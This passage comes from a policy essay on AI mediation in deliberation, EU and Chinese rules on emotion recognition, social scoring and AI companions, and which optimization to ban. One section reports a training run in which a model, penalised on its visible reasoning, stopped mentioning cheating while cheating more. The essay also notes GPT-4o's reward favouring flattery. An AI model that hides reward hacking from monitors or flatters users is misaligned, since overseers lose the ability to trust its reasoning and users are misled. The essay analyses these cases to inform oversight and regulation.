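1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
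2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts.
5. The members rank the selected drafts themselves and criticize the winner. The system then writes revised versions, and they vote again.

*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes a study of AI mediation involving 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Groups that used the AI became less divided, while groups that talked without a mediator did not.

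A faster way to consult people could be very useful. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates helped to redesign the rules, and the result was widely praised, but the process took 20 years. The paper suggests that a system could consult a thousand residents by finding common ground within a hundred groups of ten, then among clusters of those groups, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement produced at each stage.

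The same paper warns that optimizing for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. Endorsement is a proxy, and the original machine didn't assess whether the opinions it combined were well informed, so a group could endorse a mistake. The members never spoke to one another, which may have helped shy people to be frank but gave the group little chance to build trust. For this reason, *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

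*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a more basic objection from a critic named Volpe, who points out that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus and argues that optimizing for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. This objection seems right about a system that treats disagreement as a failure, but it is less persuasive against one that offers a draft for people to reject. The members of Tessler's groups could criticize the statement and vote on the revisions, so the prediction only determined what they voted on.

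Later work has given predictions a larger role. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who aren't there. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join debates on its own, write an opinion on the user's behalf and rank the proposed statements. Users can correct anything the agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

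The agents' opinions were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for the agents' opinions and 0.649 for the interview-based ones, on a measure where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user didn't make the agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues had only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views. But the results suggest that the opinions the agents gave on behalf of their users came partly from the language model.

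### Counting a vote and predicting one

Elections are hard to reconcile with the view that numbers degrade civic life. An election reduces everything a voter believes about her town to a mark on a ballot paper, and the official who counts it ignores her reasons. Most people find this respectful, because nobody checks whether her reasons are good enough and her vote counts as much as the council leader's. A census likewise helps to give each area its share of representatives and services, and the people it misses have grounds for complaint. Counting citizens equally is quite different from grading them, as in the social scoring that EU law bans.

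Democratic measurement therefore isn't wrong in itself, but the civic argument is stronger against replacing votes with predictions. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then works out who should govern.

Counting people's views and predicting them can produce different kinds of error. Suppose 5,100 of the 10,000 people in Edith's town want to keep the day centre and the rest want to close it. Software correctly predicts the views of 95 percent of those who want to close it but only 90 percent of those who want to keep it, perhaps because older residents have written less online. It will find 4,835 people in favour of keeping the centre (4,590 correctly and 245 mistakenly) and 5,165 against. The centre would close against the wishes of the majority, even though the software was right about more than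 92 percent of residents. Officials also miscount ballots, but observers can watch a recount. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may predict less well for people who don't write standard English, and such errors would not cancel out.

Better software could reduce this problem, but another objection applies even to a perfect predictor. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a public has no will independent of the procedure used to find it. Because polls, debates and elections each produce a different picture, they think officials should treat AI summaries of opinion as a guide rather than a binding decision. Similarly, Edith may have no settled view about the day centre until she has heard the arguments and has to choose, so the software would have nothing to predict before then.

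Even when she has a settled view, a vote both reveals it and gives her a share in making the decision, including the power to surprise everybody. A prediction turns her opinion into evidence that someone else uses. If the council acted on the prediction without holding the vote, she would lose her share in the decision, even if the software had predicted her vote correctly.

Members of parliament vote without asking each constituent, and Edith could appoint her daughter as a proxy, so a defender of prediction could argue that people already let others decide for them. But voters can remove a member of parliament, and Edith chooses her proxy. A Habermolt agent resembles a proxy when its user has asked for it and reads the emails, but it is more like Asimov's computer when the user has forgotten it exists.

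In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) oppose using language models for formal democratic decisions. They argue that where people have unequal power and disagree deeply, the models should not take over the parts of democracy that are valuable for their own sake, or replace fair and transparent procedures. They are more hopeful about using them in informal public life, where people look for information, find others who share their concerns and hold leaders to account.

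On that view, Edith's council could still use predictions before it decided. A model might show that hardly anyone over 80 had answered the consultation about the day centre, and estimate that most of them would want to keep it. The council should then send someone round to ask them, rather than add the estimate to the total.

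## Existing legal bans and the choice of what to ban

Edith's council could follow that advice voluntarily. Turning such a limit into law is harder, because an inspector has to be able to tell who has crossed it, and the inspection shouldn't do more harm than it prevents. The European Union and China have both tried, the EU by forbidding certain ways of measuring people and China by forbidding certain aims for AI companions.

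### Emotions at work and at school

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has forbidden the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes the article, which makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists examples such as call centres that track employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, and systems that monitor the attention of students or teachers. A workplace is any setting where people work, including shops and cars, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. So if Edith's agency operated in the EU, it couldn't use the carer's phone to grade how warm the carer sounded, because Edith's home is the carer's workplace.

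The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. People express emotions differently in different cultures and situations, so software that infers emotions has "limited reliability" and may discriminate. Employers and schools also have power over the people they would monitor, and a bad reading could lead them to treat those people worse.

In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic devices but doesn't let an employer scan staff for signs of burnout. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft. Tiredness and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so a haulage company may still check whether its drivers are falling asleep.

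The guidelines also seem to let employers use emotion recognition to train staff, an exemption that the Act doesn't mention. According to *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the personnel department must never see the results, and they must not affect promotion or the rest of the working relationship. The exemption, which a court might not accept, permits the measurement but forbids the uses that employees have most reason to fear.

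### Written words and customers

The ban covers emotions inferred from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not from the words they type. This is because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines apply the ban in the same way. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the guidelines also allow software to note that a job candidate is smiling, but not to conclude that the candidate is happy.

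Edith's agency could therefore have a language model read the carer's notes and grade how compassionate they sound. Neither of the preamble's reasons justifies treating notes differently from a voice. A tired carer may write curt notes after a kind visit, and the agency has the same power over the carer either way. A defender of the distinction could answer that people choose their words more deliberately than their tone of voice, so reading the words is less intrusive. That answer is weaker now that an employer no longer needs a person to read every message.

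The guidelines also let call centres track their customers' emotions, such as anger or impatience. This makes more sense if the main reason for the ban is unequal power rather than the software's unreliability. A caller can usually hang up or go to another company, but the software is no better at judging a caller's voice than an employee's.

But Edith is also a customer, and she can't easily end contact with the people who wash her. The ban would stop the agency from grading the carer's feelings by voice, but not Edith's. Other rules would give her some protection. The Act treats emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people concerned. It also bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice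 the Act permits may still break EU privacy law. These rules don't stop a supplier from training a voice companion on Edith's estimated comfort unless someone can show that the training is likely to harm her.

### Social scoring

The Act's ban on social scoring depends even more on how people use the score. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment. That treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

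A database of tenants could fall on either side of this line. If landlords used a record of unpaid rent to decide whom to accept, the context would be the same, and the ban would apply only if the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. If they used a score based on how people behaved on a dating app, the contexts would be unrelated. Banning this second use resembles Walzer's objection to people converting one good into all the others, except that a bad reputation carries over instead of an advantage. Lawmakers have to decide when two contexts are related, which people will sometimes disagree about, but they don't have to decide what housing or romance means.

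The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package delays some requirements, simplifies others for smaller organizations and adds restrictions on harmful uses, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the AI research project ALFIE. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) says the package keeps the law's main provisions. None of the announced changes concerns emotion inference or social scoring.

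Since 2 December 2026, an addition to the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Consent makes the images lawful, but an employee's consent doesn't lift the ban on emotion recognition at work. This difference fits the concern about power, because people may find it hard to refuse their employer.

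### China's rules on AI companions

China's rules apply to AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, as Edith's companion does. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction.

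The government had published a draft in December 2025, which appears in full in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025). City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated the final text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), which shows what changed.

| | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden aims | Replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence as "design goals" | The same aims as "service goals" |
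| Users' states | Providers must assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | No general duty to assess, but providers must act on distress and dependence that they discover |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent needed for any conversation data | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Older users | No imitating their relatives | Clear warnings and guidance on healthy use |

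The ban on fostering dependence therefore survived. "Service goals" may even be broader than "design goals", because a supplier could launch a harmless companion and only later decide to make people depend on it. The final rules also forbid pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. This covers the effect of a service as well as its aim.

The rules no longer explicitly require providers to assess users, but much of the need to do so remains. Providers must be able to warn people about excessive dependence, and must identify safety risks promptly. When they find signs of dependence, they must remind the user that the replies come from an AI system. Read literally, the rules would let a provider avoid the reminder duty by never looking for dependence, but such a provider could hardly claim to be able to warn people about it. On the day the rules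 took effect, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) described them as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

Of the laws considered here, this one comes closest to the corruption argument. It treats relationships with people as worth protecting from imitations, even when the user prefers the imitation. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University makes a similar point in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded values and procedural defence", 2026), which compares the draft with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws let users decide what relationship they want and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas the Chinese approach builds social values into the design of the service. If Edith told her supplier that she was tired of people and wanted a companion to replace them, American law as Xin describes it would leave the choice to her, but in China the supplier still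 couldn't make replacing people its goal.

The contrast is only partial, because China doesn't treat artificial companionship as bad in itself. The final rules encourage companies to develop it for old people, and they no longer ban imitating relatives, which leaves room for a companion that talks like Edith's sister. The rules are stricter for children, who may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives.

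The rules also give the state power. They forbid AI companions from generating content that conflicts with "socialist core values", and they require companies to notice when users are distressed. Under Satz's criteria, we would have to ask who gains from knowing that a user is distressed, as well as whether the user has become dependent.

### Measuring dependence in order to prevent it

Showing that an AI companion makes people dependent requires measuring how dependent they are. A law meant to protect people's emotional lives from companies may therefore require companies to examine those lives more closely.

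Some measurements will also be wrong. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 active users a month, one of the thresholds at which China requires a safety assessment, and 2 percent of them are dependent. A test that detects 80 percent of dependent users and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 by mistake. About three in four flags would be wrong, which may be tolerable when a flag leads to a message on a screen. That error rate would be much less tolerable in a test for suicidal users, because the Chinese rules require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone's life seems to be in danger.

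The line between fondness and dependence is also unclear. When the rules were still a draft, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, expected that national standards would have to be written later, partly because numerical thresholds are so complex to define. Some critics want finer distinctions. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI services"), propose using people's mental condition, as well as criteria such as age, to decide who needs special protection. That would help a depressed 40-year-old man, whom the current rules treat like any other adult, but someone would first have to establish that he was depressed.

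A dependence score gives a supplier the information it would need to make people more dependent. If the supplier knows which evenings left Edith most attached, it can warn her or produce more evenings like them. The limit on training with sensitive information helps, since health details count as sensitive under Chinese privacy law, but Edith could agree to the training by ticking a box.

Some of the Chinese rules avoid most of this difficulty because they regulate what the companion does. Providers must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. An inspector could check this without collecting data about real users by saying goodbye to a companion several hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Providers must also remind every user of the time after every two hours of continuous use, which only requires tracking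 how long a session has lasted. These rules would miss a companion that let Edith leave every night when she asked but still gradually replaced her friends. To detect that, a regulator would need to survey some users, but it wouldn't need a dependence score for all of them.

According to Latham & Watkins, when no other law sets a penalty, the fines are about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations and up to about $30,000 when someone's life or health suffers. A large supplier could easily pay these fines, so the regulator's power to order it to stop offering the service probably matters more.

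### Choosing which act to ban

The EU and Chinese rules apply at different points between collecting information and training a system on it. A legislator who wanted to protect Edith could choose among four of these points.

| Act banned | What the ban prevents | What it costs | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Leaks, spying and every later use | Discoveries such as shortened visits or worsening pain | Access to devices and databases |
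| Computing a score | Grading individuals and comparing them | Early warnings and evidence of unequal treatment | Access to software and its results |
| Setting targets for people | Pressure on staff to raise the number | Benefits like those of the hospital waiting-time target | Pay rules, contracts and staff who will talk |
| Training on the score | Systems that learn to exploit whatever the score misses | Any improvement the training would have brought | The reward, training records and tests of the finished system |

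A ban on collecting data is the most thorough, because nobody can misuse data that doesn't exist. It also does the most unintended harm. If the New York hospital had been barred from recording its cancer patients' symptoms, the nurses would have received no alerts.

A ban on scoring has become harder to enforce. When grading a thousand visit notes took a week, some staff would have known about it. Now a manager can have a language model grade them over lunch, read the ranking and delete it. If the agency is allowed to keep the notes, an inspector might never find out that the scores existed.

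Targets for staff are easier to detect because staff have to know about a target for it to motivate them. If the agency pays a bonus for high satisfaction scores, dozens of carers know about it and any of them can report it. Hints from a supervisor are harder to prove, but the carers who hear them are still witnesses.

Few witnesses could report how an AI companion was trained, because the companion can't be expected to complain and Edith can't see what it was rewarded for. But far fewer companies train companions than employ carers, and engineers at the companion companies normally keep records of what they rewarded. With those records, a regulator could check a handful of suppliers instead of thousands of agencies. The drawbacks of a ban would also be easier to limit, because the supplier could still measure comfort and use the results to find faults.

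The main weakness of a training ban is that a supplier can switch to another reward with much the same effect. A list of forbidden rewards would soon be out of date, so regulators would also have to test the effects of permitted ones by measuring attachment in a sample of users.

A supplier could also optimize a score without using it as a reward in training. Suppose it trains twenty versions of the companion with small random differences, releases the one with the highest subscription renewals, and makes twenty variations of that one. After ten rounds it will have selected strongly for whatever keeps people subscribing, although it never used the renewal figures in training. So a ban on optimizing has to cover repeated selection as well as rewards.

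That creates a problem for useful measurements, because Neth's advice to stop when things get worse also uses a measurement to reject versions. The difference is how much selecting the supplier does. Withdrawing one companion because its users have stopped seeing their friends involves very little, but a supplier that keeps adjusting the companion until it passes the test may only have learned how to pass. It would help if an outside body ran the test, changed the questions from time to time and told the supplier only whether the companion had passed.

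### Reading a model's reasoning without rewarding it

Google already follows a rule of this kind in a different area. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it to check, for example, whether a model plans to cheat on a task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in this reasoning. Engineers can measure how often the reasoning mentions cheating, but they don't train the model to mention it less.

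Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives results from a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning as well. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

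Judging by its reasoning alone, the model would have seemed to be becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned rewards, the model kept mentioning cheating at a roughly constant rate, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning cheating in the first run. This is only one small run and one comparison, but it is direct evidence that training against a warning sign can remove the sign without fixing the problem.

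The same could happen if a supplier penalized its companion for signs of dependence in users. The Google case therefore supports measuring dependence without training on the result, even when the training is meant to reduce dependence.

Google's rule exists because engineers want to keep a useful measurement accurate, and training on it would make it less so. The rule doesn't assume that reasoning is too precious to optimize. A supplier that wanted to know whether its users were lonely would have the same reason to leave their answers out of the reward. But a supplier that cared only about renewals would lose little if the answers became unreliable, so it might take a law to make it do what Google does voluntarily.

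### What developers promise about engagement

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that discourage their models from seeking attachment. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells Claude not to flatter people or "actively optimize for engagement or reliance". It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping them find other sources.

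In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models. Under this section, the models are meant to support people's connections with others, and language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance is discouraged. Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that it cared more about whether people did what they came to ChatGPT to do than about how long they spent using it.

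These rules show that a large AI company can reject engagement as an aim and still attract customers. They would be difficult to turn into law as they stand. A model can assess whether Edith would endorse her reliance if she reflected on it, but an inspector would struggle to prove that she wouldn't.

They also mostly govern how the model should behave, whereas a ban on optimizing would govern what the company rewards. A model's reward can conflict with its written rules. OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward without intending to make it flatter people, and a written rule against flattery wouldn't by itself have revealed that the ratings favoured flattery. Edith's supplier could likewise tell its companion to encourage her friendships while training it on a reward that rises whenever she stays at home to talk. Someone outside the company would have to see the reward to find out whether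 the company keeps its promise.
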